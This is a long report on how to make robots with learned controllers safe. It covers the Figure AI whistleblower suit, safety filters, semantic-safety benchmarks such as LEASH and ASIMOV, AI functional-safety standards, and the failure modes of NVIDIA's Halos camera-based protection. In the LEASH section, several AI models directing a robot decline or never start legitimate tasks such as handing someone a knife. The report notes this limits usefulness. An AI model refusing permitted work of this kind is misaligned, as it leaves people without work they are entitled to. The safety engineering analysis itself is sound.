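The best-known safety dispute over humanoids is about a firing, not an injury. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns and had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

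Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot gouged a steel refrigerator door and that impact tests measured more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain. Mike Kalil's blog post *'Skull-Cracking Force'* lists further allegations, including near misses and a decision to drop the certification of an emergency stop.

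Figure denies the claims, attributes the firing to poor performance and plans to contest the suit, according to AllMind, a weak source because its news summaries are machine-written. There seem to be no public reports of a ruling or settlement as of early December 2026, so the allegations remain untested. Figure's humanoids use learned models, but it is unclear from press accounts whether a learned model was controlling the robot in the refrigerator incident or the impact tests.

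Gruendel claims that Figure had no formal safety procedures and no system for reporting incidents when he arrived, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. If that is true, the company may have no reliable count of near misses from that time.

The blog Failure First mentions a $51 million suit against Tesla and the robot maker FANUC, but it seems to confuse two separate incidents, so its date and location for the accident are unreliable. The companies' responses to the suit and the status of the case are unclear. FANUC mainly makes conventional industrial arms, and there is no good evidence that a learned controller was involved. The case shouldn't count as an injury caused by physical AI unless such evidence emerges.

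### Why there is no injury rate for learned controllers

An injury rate requires a count of injuries and a measure of exposure, and both are missing for robots with learned controllers. In the period Layne studied, the national coding system had no separate code for robots or their control software, though the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering adding robot codes when Layne wrote. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* reports that injury databases also lack details about how robot incidents happened. NIOSH and a few state agencies investigate individual deaths closely, which helps explain causes but doesn't produce a rate.

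Robot hours are a poor measure of workers' exposure to robots. Suppose two fleets each run for 100,000 hours and injure three people. In the first, someone is within reach of a robot for 1,000 of those hours, and in the second for 50,000. Both fleets have the same injury rate per robot hour, but the rate per hour with someone within reach is 50 times higher in the first.

Deaths are also too rare to give an early warning. If 300,000 conventional robots caused two deaths a year, 1,000 robots with learned controllers, each ten times as deadly, would cause about one death every 15 years. Regulators would need data on minor injuries and near misses to notice the higher risk sooner.

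Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number whenever it injures someone, and Sanders and colleagues want more structured and detailed accounts in OSHA's reports. For learned controllers, a model number isn't enough, because the same arm can run a fixed program one month and a new policy the next. A useful report would also include:

- the software version, and whether a learned policy, a fixed program or a remote operator was controlling the robot
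- what the person was doing, and whether the robot was in normal operation or under maintenance
- which safety functions should have acted, and whether they did
- the robot's speed, its load and the part of the body it hit

Employers would also have to record how many hours people spend within reach of each type of robot, including types that have never hurt anyone. Site access logs and the robots' own sensors could supply some of this information. However, a robot that fails to detect a worker will also fail to record that worker's time nearby, so someone would need to check the figures independently.

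## Can a learned controller be kept within safe limits?

Nobody has an injury rate for learned controllers, so engineers usually try not to depend on the policy for safety. The policy does the task, while a separate, simpler system limits the robot's speed, force and working area, and can stop it. This works for hazards that engineers can describe as a distance, a speed or a force, but it would not prevent a robot from gently placing a hot pan in someone's hands.

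### A policy that doesn't have to be safe

In a typical arrangement, the policy sends its proposed movement to the robot's ordinary controller, which drives the motors. A safety controller with its own sensors checks the robot's actual speed and position and detects people nearby. It can stop the robot whatever the policy proposes, and the policy can't change the safety controller's settings.

The best argument for this design is that nobody has to prove the policy safe. Suppose the policy drives the robot towards someone once an hour, and the protective stop fails dangerously once in a million hours. When the stop fails, the next approach causes an accident, which reveals the fault. If someone then repairs the stop, accidents of this kind happen about once in a million hours, however bad the policy is. Without the stop, developers would need about 3 million accident-free hours after every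 retraining to show the same rate. The evidence for the stop still holds after retraining, as long as the robot's speed, load and stopping time stay within the values used to design it.

The calculation covers only faults in the equipment. If engineers put the scanner in the wrong place, it will miss people every time.

In *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, July 2026), Bearman argues that AI may plan a robot's route but should never decide whether the robot stops before reaching a worker. A warehouse vehicle can weigh 3,000 pounds, and Bearman writes that an AI-based safety system has no true fail-safe because nobody fully understands how it will behave in every situation. Bearman argues that the system that stops the robot should follow defined, verifiable logic and work even when the navigation system misreads its surroundings.

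That is persuasive for collisions, which a scanner and a speed limit can prevent without understanding the scene. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* similarly recommends pairing the model with safety-critical low-level controllers that prevent collisions and regulate force. Bearman's rule also allows AI as an extra safeguard, provided nobody relies on it.

### Switching to a trusted controller

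Sometimes a robot needs to do more than stop. It may have to steer aside or put down its load. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, pairs the learned controller with a simple, trusted one and uses a monitor to switch control between them. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update them during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

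*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the trusted controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it doesn't have to be able to do the task. For a cart, braking may be enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives an example from aircraft, Auto GCAS, which prevents crashes into the ground by taking over and flying a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

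The hard part is deciding when to switch, because engineers have to draw a clear line between safe and unsafe states, as *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) points out. They need to show that:

- the trusted controller can keep the robot safe from any state in which it might take over
- the monitor switches before the robot leaves those states, even if the policy does the worst thing it can before the next check
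- the monitor's sensors are accurate enough to tell the difference
- control returns to the policy only when the robot is safe and stable, so that it doesn't flip back and forth between the two controllers.

The second requirement is easy to get wrong. The cart in the earlier example needs 0.79 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the cart covers another 0.15 metres between checks, so switching at 0.79 metres is too late. The policy might also be accelerating the cart. At 2 m/s², the cart would reach 1.7 metres per second by the next check and need 1.14 metres in total, so the monitor has to switch when a stationary person is still 1.14 metres away.

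For more complicated movements, software can calculate the reachable set, meaning every position the robot could get to within a certain time. It does the same for people and other vehicles. If the robot's set overlaps with one of theirs, the monitor switches to the trusted controller.

If the trusted controller is complex, proving in advance that it always works can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof. In such designs, the software lets the policy act only if the robot would still have a safe plan afterwards, and otherwise follows the last plan that passed this check. The paper's case studies include groups of F-16 aircraft that provably avoid collisions even though their neural networks sometimes output unsafe commands.

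These checks are only as good as the software's model of the robot, including its stopping distance.

### Control barrier functions

A safety filter intervenes more gently than a switch. It checks each action the policy proposes and changes it only if it would break a limit. Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive when the robot's state x is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter keeps h(x) ≥ 0 by requiring

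dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α sets how fast the robot may use up its remaining margin. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, so a robot that starts on the safe side never crosses the limit. Of all the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy wanted:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

where u_policy is the policy's action and u is the one the robot carries out.

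Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from people, so h is the distance minus 1. When someone is 1.5 metres away, h is 0.5. With α = 2 per second, the distance may shrink by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre per second. If the sensor could overestimate the distance by 0.2 metres, the filter must use 1.3 metres instead. Then h is 0.3, and the distance may shrink by at most 0.6 metres per second.

The closing speed includes the person's own movement. Without the sensor error, if they walk towards the robot at 0.8 metres per second, the robot may approach at only 0.2. If they walk at 1.6, it would have to back away at 0.6, which may be impossible for an arm bolted to the floor. No filter can keep a robot a metre from someone determined to walk up to it, so a more realistic requirement is that the robot has stopped by the time they could touch it.

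The robot also needs brakes strong enough to follow the rule. If the person stands still and the robot approaches as fast as the filter allows, it must brake at α times its speed. In this example that is 2 m/s², the most the real cart can manage. With α = 4, the filter would allow 2 m/s at the same distance but require braking at 8 m/s². Engineers must therefore choose α from measurements of the real machine.

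### Filters on learned policies

A safety filter that makes a collision less likely can still cause the robot to fail at its task. Suppose the policy commands the robot to move at 1.4 metres per second towards a person and 0.5 metres per second to the side. If the filter reduces only the speed towards the person, to 1 metre per second, the robot's path turns by about 7 degrees. If none of the human demonstrations included such a detour, the robot may end up in a situation the policy was never trained on.

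Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid this by slowing the robot along its intended path without changing the path itself. In the example, the sideways speed would also fall, to about 0.36 metres per second. Their filter works as follows:

1. The policy proposes a sequence of several actions, which software turns into a smooth trajectory.
2. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter calculates where the robot and nearby people could be.
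3. It checks that the robot could still stop in time, or slow to a harmless speed if the task allows contact.
4. If the check fails, the robot brakes along the last trajectory that passed.

The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing down doesn't in itself look unfamiliar to it.

Römer and colleagues tested this filter on a real robot in three tasks: sorting blocks while a person took some of them, taking blocks from a moving hand, and feeding someone with a fork. The policies succeeded about 80% of the time with or without the filter. With it, they succeeded up to 37 percentage points more often than with filters that change the robot's path. The case for the filter's safety rests on a proof that assumes the system knows where people are to within a fixed error and that they can't exceed a certain speed and acceleration.

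In simulation, the policies succeeded 91% of the time with an ordinary arm controller and no filter, but only 4% of the time with a control barrier function. With the new filter, they succeeded 69% of the time when no contact was allowed and 72% when light contact was allowed. The filter itself seems to have had almost no effect on the success rate, which was 70% with the new trajectory software and the filter switched off. The new software probably explains most of the drop from 91%.

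The 4% is not typical of every filter. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports that its filter barely changed a vision-language-action model's task success, from 62.9% to 61.4%. The share of episodes with a collision fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, which is still more than a quarter. The share completed without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. More than half of the unfiltered model's successes therefore involved a collision, which the success rate alone does not show. When only recorded contacts are counted, collisions fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

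A filter with a mathematical guarantee can still allow collisions if its information is wrong or incomplete. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared filters that received the true state of the simulated scene with filters that used images and text. Those given the true state completed more tasks with similar or fewer collisions, while those using images and text still collided often on some tasks. Comparisons between filters therefore need to account for the information each one had. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026), for example, the two rival filters received the simulated person's exact position, while the new one relied on the robot's own sensors.

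The hazards in these tests can also be fairly easy to avoid. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses obstacles that move in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stop. The researchers made the obstacles slower than the robot's arm so that a competent filter should succeed. A worker who grabs a falling part moves faster and less predictably than these obstacles.

Filters sometimes stop a robot unnecessarily. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS built a set of safety checks around a simulated arm for Hitachi and ran 10,000 scenarios in which a worker entered the arm's workspace. According to the institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, each check made the system safer and the combination worked best, but the checks sometimes intervened when the arm would have finished safely without them. The institute calls the loss of productivity acceptable but gives no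 figure. In *VLPSA* (2026), some tasks failed because the policy repeatedly tried to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

### What the limits miss

A robot can stay within its speed, force and distance limits and still injure people. Bearman gives an example from 2018, when a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent during normal operation. The safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital.

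Bearman proposes assessing the risks at each site before the robot is installed. That is practical if the robot handles ten kinds of part, but much harder if a vision-language-action model lets it pick up anything in the building. Force limits don't help if the robot is holding a part that has just left an oven, because even a light touch from the part can burn someone.

A robot can create a hazard even when it moves slowly with nobody nearby. If it puts a heavy box on top of a light one, the stack may collapse an hour later on a forklift. A protective stop can also make a load fall. If the friction coefficient between two plastic-wrapped boxes is 0.2, the upper one starts to slide when the cart carrying them brakes at more than 0.2 × 9.8 = 1.96 m/s². The real cart brakes at 2 m/s², so a stop that protects a person in front of it could make a box fall on someone beside it.

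An instruction can also be harmful only in certain circumstances. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose AI models that directed a robot arm on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a real robot. In one pair of instructions, the robot moves a hot pan onto a board and then puts it in the user's hands. In another test, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water. The researchers point out that a robot can avoid every collision and still put an electronic device in water.

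They then added two safeguards. The model directing the robot received a set of written safety rules, and a second AI model scored each task and action for safety against the same rules, using the camera images. It also checked the robot before it opened its gripper or poured anything. If a score was too low, the robot didn't proceed. The table gives the results for the 13 tasks on the real robot, with one run per task:

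| Model | Harmful runs, before and after | Safe successes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 → 0 | 9 → 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 → 0 | 6 → 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 → 0 | 7 → 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 → 0 | 8 → 11 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10 → 5 | 3 → 7 |

"Harmful" includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Refusing a dangerous instruction in time counts as a safe success.

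The improvement is impressive, but 13 runs without harm are compatible with a true harm rate as high as 21%. In the larger simulated tests, with 276 runs per model, the harm rate fell from 11.2% to zero for GPT-6 Astra, but only from 9.1% to 5.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. Zhu and colleagues considered it too expensive to test the second model's checks and the written rules separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

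The four models with no harmful runs all failed to finish the same two tasks: moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. In many trials the robot didn't start the movement, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks in simulation. Refusing is safer than cutting someone, but a robot that refuses most jobs near people doesn't solve the problem of working beside them.

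Checks on meaning don't replace physical limits. Grok 4.7 caused some of its harm by moving the robot unstably, and it hit both the table and a camera on the robot's wrist. Altered inputs can also mislead models of this kind.

### ASIMOV and Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind calls this kind of common-sense caution semantic safety. Its ASIMOV benchmark uses real scenes and hospital injury reports to test whether models recognise physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. A model reads a description of a situation, sometimes with an image, and judges whether an instruction is desirable. The researchers compare its answers with human judgements. They also tried giving models a "constitution" of written rules, some of which other AI models had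 drafted from the data. The best set-up agreed with people in 84.3% of cases.

The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, adds generated videos of situations that turn dangerous and questions about what a particular robot can safely do. Examples in *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* include whether a box is too heavy to lift and whether to hand a child a hot coffee. These tests measure whether a model recognises danger, but a robot also has to respond in time.

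ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind introduced in July 2026, comes closer to that. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a model directing a robot refuses tasks that break its operating limits, stops the robot when hardware fails or someone comes too close, avoids tasks the robot probably can't do, and asks a person for help when an instruction is unclear.

The same launch included Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's work and leaves the movements to a vision-language-action model. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software vendor's blog post, relays the company's results on two simpler safety tests:

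| Model | Followed safety instructions | Human proximity test at 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. ER 2 is a large improvement on ER 1.6, released about four months earlier, but 93% is still far too low for a protective stop. If people came within a metre of a robot 20 times a day and the model was wrong in 7% of cases, it would make more than one mistake a day. ER 2 may also be too slow. Utomo notes that the streaming version accepts at most one camera image per second, and a person can walk 1.6 metres in that time.

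Google DeepMind doesn't offer the model as a safety function. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to use the model for safety-critical applications, including any where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. On an earlier page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, it says that its models' ability to stop when people approach "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

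Language models are more useful for judgements that a scanner can't make, such as recognising a can of bear repellent, than for enforcing a minimum distance, which conventional equipment can already do. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests whether language models directing a humanoid keep to five fixed rules, such as stopping when someone comes too close. The researchers treat these rules as a minimum test of the models' ability, and see rules that depend on context as the reason to involve a language model in safety at all.

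If a learned model stops a robot by mistake, the factory usually loses only a little time. Restarting by mistake is much more dangerous, as the forklift death in Layne's study shows. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that in Google DeepMind's tests, ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work by itself once the area was clear. A learned model can therefore be allowed to request a stop, but a separate safety system should decide when the robot may move again.

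## Can a learned system be trusted to detect people?

A learned detector is fairly easy to accept if it can only add stops to those triggered by the robot's existing scanner, because the scanner still covers anyone the detector misses. Companies also want learned detectors to remove stops by deciding when the robot can ignore its scanner. Anyone the detector misses may then have no other protection. In one test on everyday photographs, a widely used detector missed more than a third of the people, and standard methods of warning about such errors barely helped.

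### Why put AI in the safety function?

Laser scanners and light curtains can detect an object, but they can't distinguish a person from a pallet, so the robot has to stop for both. NVIDIA gives the example of driverless forklifts that load trailers. Their onboard sensors can register the cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, which makes the forklift slow down sharply or stop. Switching the sensors off would prevent this, but then nothing would stop the forklift for a person in the trailer.

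A camera with a learned detector could tell people from cargo, and one mounted on the wall could cover corners that the forklift's own sensors can't. NVIDIA, which is selling the product, advertises fewer false stops and more throughput. Needless stops do matter for safety as well as output, since many of the deaths in Layne's study happened when someone approached a robot to fix it.

Bearman's objection to relying on AI to stop a robot is even stronger when the AI can switch off a conventional stop.

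### Wrong answers from working hardware

Performance levels work well for parts that break, such as relays. But a detector can miss a kneeling worker even when its processor works and its software runs as written, and it will miss the worker again the next time it gets the same image. Unlike a second relay, a second processor running the same model wouldn't help, because it would miss the same worker.

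A detector that learns from examples may fail on people who don't resemble those examples. Safety engineers call this a systematic failure, meaning that it has a definite cause and goes away only if somebody changes the design or the way people use it. Ordinary software bugs are systematic failures too. Developers reduce them by writing a specification and testing the program against it, but nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like to a camera, so developers supply examples instead.

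If 20 people a day walk into a loading area and the detector misses one entry in 1,000, it misses someone every 50 days on average. To stay below one missed entry per million hours, the upper limit for PL d, it could miss only about one entry in 830,000. By the rule of three for runs without failures, developers would need about 2.5 million entries without a miss to show this. Collecting that many at one loading area would take more than 300 years.

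Taking more pictures of each person helps less when the pictures are alike. If a detector missed people in 10% of images at random, it would miss the same person in ten pictures in a row only once in 10 billion cases. But someone kneeling behind a pallet looks almost the same in all ten, so a detector that misses them in the first will probably miss them in the rest.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI

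ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, notes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition.

The report classifies each use of AI in two ways. The first is the role that the AI plays. The examples in this table are illustrations and don't come from the report:

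| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A detector that decides when a forklift may ignore its scanner |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A learned check for faults in a camera |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system; B1 if the resulting function can decide automatically, B2 if it can't | A tool that helps engineers design a protective stop |
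| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A policy that determines how often the protective stop has to act |
| D | Isolated, so that it can't affect the safety function | A stock-forecasting model on a separate computer |

Level C also includes AI that adds protection, as long as the risk would be acceptable without it. A detector can therefore be at level C if it only adds stops, but at level A1 if it can switch the scanner off.

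The second part of the classification is how well engineers can show that the technology has the properties a safety function needs. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing, and no known set of methods is enough for Class III. The software libraries that run a neural network can be in Class I, but the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III. A company that wants to use a learned detector at level A1 therefore has to show that the detector belongs in Class II, and the report doesn't give a miss rate that would settle this.

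At every level except D, the classification allows only models that stop learning before they go into use. This conflicts with the argument in *Position* that deployed robots should keep learning.

The technical report provides information but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will add them. BSI, the British standards body, says the new document covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled machines, and AI tools for designing safety functions. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a new project in May 2024. Part 2 is guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 gives examples. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026, so at least that part was still some way from publication in the spring. If a vendor says its product follows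 TS 22440, the buyer should ask which part and draft.

### Inside NVIDIA's Halos

NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics is a set of computers, software and inspection services for safety functions that use AI. One part of it, the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, is an open-source design that monitors a site through cameras mounted around it instead of relying only on the robot's own sensors. It works like this:

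1. A learned model detects people and vehicles in the camera images and tracks them. Software turns their movements into events, which NVIDIA's *Deploy AI Perception* divides into three types: someone enters or leaves a zone, crosses a virtual line, or comes too close to a machine.
2. A separate monitor checks the same video for out-of-distribution input, meaning images unlike those the model can be relied on to handle.
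3. Another program combines events that seem to describe the same occurrence, even if they come from different cameras or slightly different times, and puts the most severe first, as NVIDIA's *Safety Event Integrator (SEI)* explains. It discards events that arrive too late.
4. A state machine, which is a small program with fixed rules, decides what to do and sends the robot a command.

The state machine can run on the safety island, a part of NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer with its own power and clock. This protects the decision from crashes in the AI software. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* also gives two other options, in which the state machine shares the main processor with other software. In all three, the state machine receives only the events and has no independent view of the loading area, so it can't correct a wrong count of people before applying its rules.

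### A person the cameras miss

The main example of this design is a forklift that loads trailers. NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* gives the rule, which comes down to

protection off = forklift in trailer AND people counted in trailer = 0 AND nobody detected at the gate

In all other cases, the forklift's onboard protection stays on. The software counts people by adding one when someone crosses a line at the trailer's entrance going in and subtracting one when someone crosses it going out.

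Suppose a worker walks in behind a tall stack of boxes, and the cameras miss the worker at both the gate and the line. The count stays at zero, so when the forklift drives in, the rule is satisfied and the system switches off the sensors that might have stopped the forklift. Every component works correctly, so the system has no fault to report.

Two workers who walk in side by side could cause the same problem. If the cameras count them as one person and one of them leaves, the count returns to zero with the other still inside. Missing someone on the way out is harmless, because the count stays too high and the forklift's protection stays on. Staff would notice that error because the forklift would be slow, but they might not notice a count that is too low, because it makes the forklift work faster.

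The system can also lose track of people when it restarts. After certain faults, the decision maker turns the forklift's protection back on and keeps it on until it receives a release request. It then clears its memory, which presumably includes the count. The decision maker can't check whether the trailer and the zone at its gate are empty, so NVIDIA tells operators to check this themselves before requesting a release. However, the example program that receives the commands automatically sends a release request when it restarts. If the fault has gone by then, the system returns to normal even if no one has looked inside the trailer.

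The example also assumes a single forklift. If several enter the area, the system may not reliably match its commands to the right one, according to NVIDIA's *Known Limitations*.

### Late and lost messages

Discarding late events makes sense for a distance but less sense for a count. A person's position five seconds ago is a poor guide to where they are now, but someone who walked into the trailer five seconds ago is probably still there. If the system discards the message about their entry, the count stays at zero. The check at the gate is less vulnerable because it uses a continuous stream of images, so the next message can make up for a late one. The count has no such backup, because each person crosses the line only once on the way in.

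The later stages of the system handle lost messages well. The decision maker checks that messages arrive in sequence, and it turns protection back on if one is missing or if no fresh information arrives for too long. The earlier stages are weaker. NVIDIA warns that the software that reads the camera events silently drops messages it can't parse, so the decision maker gets no sign that they were sent.

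The connection to the forklift matters even more, because a command to turn protection back on has no effect if it doesn't arrive. The decision maker doesn't automatically resend a command that fails to go out. If the forklift doesn't acknowledge a command within three seconds, the decision maker logs a warning, and NVIDIA says external safety measures are then necessary.

The receiving program also checks for a regular signal, or heartbeat, from the decision maker. It counts the first missed heartbeat after 5 seconds and another every 5.5 seconds after that. By default it reports a fault after ten missed heartbeats, which takes 5 + 9 × 5.5 = 54.5 seconds. In that time, a forklift moving at one metre per second could drive to the end of a 16-metre trailer and back out with its protection off. The guide's sample commands set the limit to 100 missed heartbeats, or about nine minutes, although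 NVIDIA says this setting is only for demonstrations.

The receiving program is an example that stands in for a real forklift's controller. An integrator can shorten the timeout, or make protection turn back on whenever the forklift stops receiving permission to leave it off. The second approach is safer because a broken connection then turns protection back on. Either way, the integrator must build and test this part.

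### A change in the lighting

Halos' monitor learns what each camera's picture normally looks like, including its brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* lists the problems the monitor can then recognise, such as a blocked or fogged lens, poor focus, abnormal lighting and lost video. At startup, the monitor sensibly treats every camera as untrustworthy until that camera has sent a series of good images.

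These checks measure the whole image, so a local change may have little effect on them. If the inside of the trailer fills a tenth of the image and its light fails, halving that area's brightness, the average brightness falls by only about 5%. That could be within the camera's normal range, even though a worker in dark clothes has become almost invisible. The drop in contrast might set off the monitor, but an engineer would have to test this at the site with the trailer light off.

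The monitor can also learn too narrow a range of conditions. NVIDIA's sample command records each camera for 300 seconds. Five minutes at noon won't include dusk or headlights, so the monitor may raise false alarms later. Recording for longer would prevent some of those alarms but might also teach the monitor to accept light in which the detector works badly. The monitor also responds to real problems with a delay, because it waits until a change has lasted for a while.

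NVIDIA's launch announcement says that out-of-distribution input makes the system turn the forklift's protection back on until conditions recover. The technical guides are less clear about a single bad camera. They tell the decision maker to discard events from any camera the monitor has marked unhealthy, but they list only the failure of all safety-relevant cameras, not of one, among the faults that lock protection on. If the bad camera was the only one with a view of the worker, discarding its events could remove the only sign that the worker is there. Installers should cover each camera in turn and check what the forklift does.

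A site can also run the system without the monitor, which NVIDIA advises if the hardware the monitor needs is unavailable. The monitor is off by default in the set-up for testing the safety computer with simulated camera images, so results from that set-up do not show how well the monitor works.

### How often do detectors and monitors miss people?

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on 2,693 everyday photographs containing 10,777 labelled people. The detector found 64.3% of them. They then added monitors that reject images in which the detector has probably missed someone, and measured how many people it found in the remaining images. They set each monitor to reject about 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone.

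| Monitor | People found in accepted images | People missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 35.7% |
| Three standard out-of-distribution monitors | 65.1% to 65.5% | 34.5% to 34.9% |
| Monitor trained on the detector's misses | 84.5% | 15.5% |

The standard monitors hardly helped because they detect unfamiliar images, and most of the misses were in ordinary ones. Given one image with a missed person and one without, they would identify the one with the miss 52.5% to 54.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The new monitor would do so 92.9% of the time.

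The new monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model. It learned from examples of the detector's successes and failures to treat agreement between the signals as a sign that the detector has found everyone, and disagreement as a sign of a miss. The standard monitors learned only from images without misses, so comparing them with the new monitor isn't entirely fair, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. Another monitor that learned from failures but used only DINO's signals reached 69.1%, which suggests that training on failures and comparing the two models' signals both matter.

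In rain, snow and fog, the new monitor raised the share of people the detector found from 66.1% to 71.4%. The standard monitors did better when images were unfamiliar. On sketches, for example, one of them raised the share from 24.9% to 34.1%, more than the new monitor did. Out-of-distribution monitoring therefore helps when a scene is unusual, but not when a person is half hidden in an ordinary one.

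These miss rates aren't predictions for a factory. The photographs contain four people on average, many of whom are presumably small or partly hidden. The test also counted a person as missed if the detector's box was in roughly the right place but didn't match the labelled outline closely enough. A detector trained for the view from a fixed camera above a loading area should do much better. The test also doesn't measure the performance of Halos' monitor, which checks picture quality instead of the detector's internal signals.

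The results show that a monitor can work as designed and still let most of the misses through. They also show that catching more misses brings more false alarms. If a camera supplies ten images a second and the monitor wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row would prevent most of these but delay the response to a real miss. The new monitor also has to run DINO alongside the detector on every image, which adds a delay that Zimmermann and colleagues leave for future work.

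An overall miss rate is not enough for a safety decision, because it can hide a much higher rate for the people most at risk. If 98% of workers in the test images are standing and 2% are crouching, a detector that misses 0.1% of the standing workers and 20% of the crouching ones has an overall miss rate of only about 0.5%. Zimmermann and colleagues mention workers in unusual poses as people a detector may miss, but they don't report results by pose or clothing. A factory would need separate tests with people who are kneeling, lying down, partly hidden behind goods, or wearing rain gear or a hood, in all the lighting conditions found there. Even if the detector missed no one in 300 staged entries of one kind, the true miss rate for that kind could still be as high as 1%.

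Conventional scanners have an easier test because they only have to detect something the size of the test cylinders in ISO 3691-4, whatever the person is wearing, and don't have to recognise it as a person.

### What has been certified?

NVIDIA describes parts of Halos as certified, capable, inspected or available, and these words mean different things. Its *Robotics Safety* calls the IGX hardware both "certifiable" and "certified", and refers readers to third-party documents to find out which configurations an assessment covers.

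| Part | Status, according to NVIDIA |
|---|---|
| Safety island in the IGX Thor computer | "SIL 3 capable", meaning suitable for a safety function at the second-highest level of IEC 61508 if the rest of the function qualifies |
| Halos Core, the operating system | Certified to automotive safety standards; the versions for IGX Thor are in early access |
| Trailer loading | A safety concept that TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, has inspected |
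| Monitoring the distance between people and a Digit robot | Preview |
| Halos middleware for robots | Available, but not yet for safety applications |

A certified chip reliably runs the calculations it receives, and a certified operating system keeps one program from disrupting another. Neither certificate covers whether the detector can find a crouching worker, because that depends on the trained model, the cameras and the site. TÜV Rheinland's inspection of the safety concept suggests that outside experts have examined the design, but it doesn't certify an installation or establish how often the cameras at a particular site will miss someone.

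NVIDIA sells the platform and also runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, whose experts check whether customers have integrated it correctly. NVIDIA says it also holds the chair for IEC 61508 and TS 22440. Company experts know the technology well and often lead work on standards, as Nelson Shea of Universal Robots did for ISO 10218. But NVIDIA profits if more companies accept AI in safety functions and if they find its platform the easiest to certify.

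The American accreditation body ANAB has accredited the lab, and customers take the lab's certificate to a separate company, such as TÜV SÜD or UL Solutions, for final certification. However, NVIDIA promotes the arrangement partly because customers don't need to have the platform evaluated again from scratch. An error in the original assessment could therefore affect many products. A buyer should ask who tested the person detector, which people they tested it on, and whether the certification company saw the results.

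### Agility's plan for Digit

Agility wants its humanoid to detect people with onboard sensors. NVIDIA says Agility is building IGX Thor and Halos into its own human-detection system.

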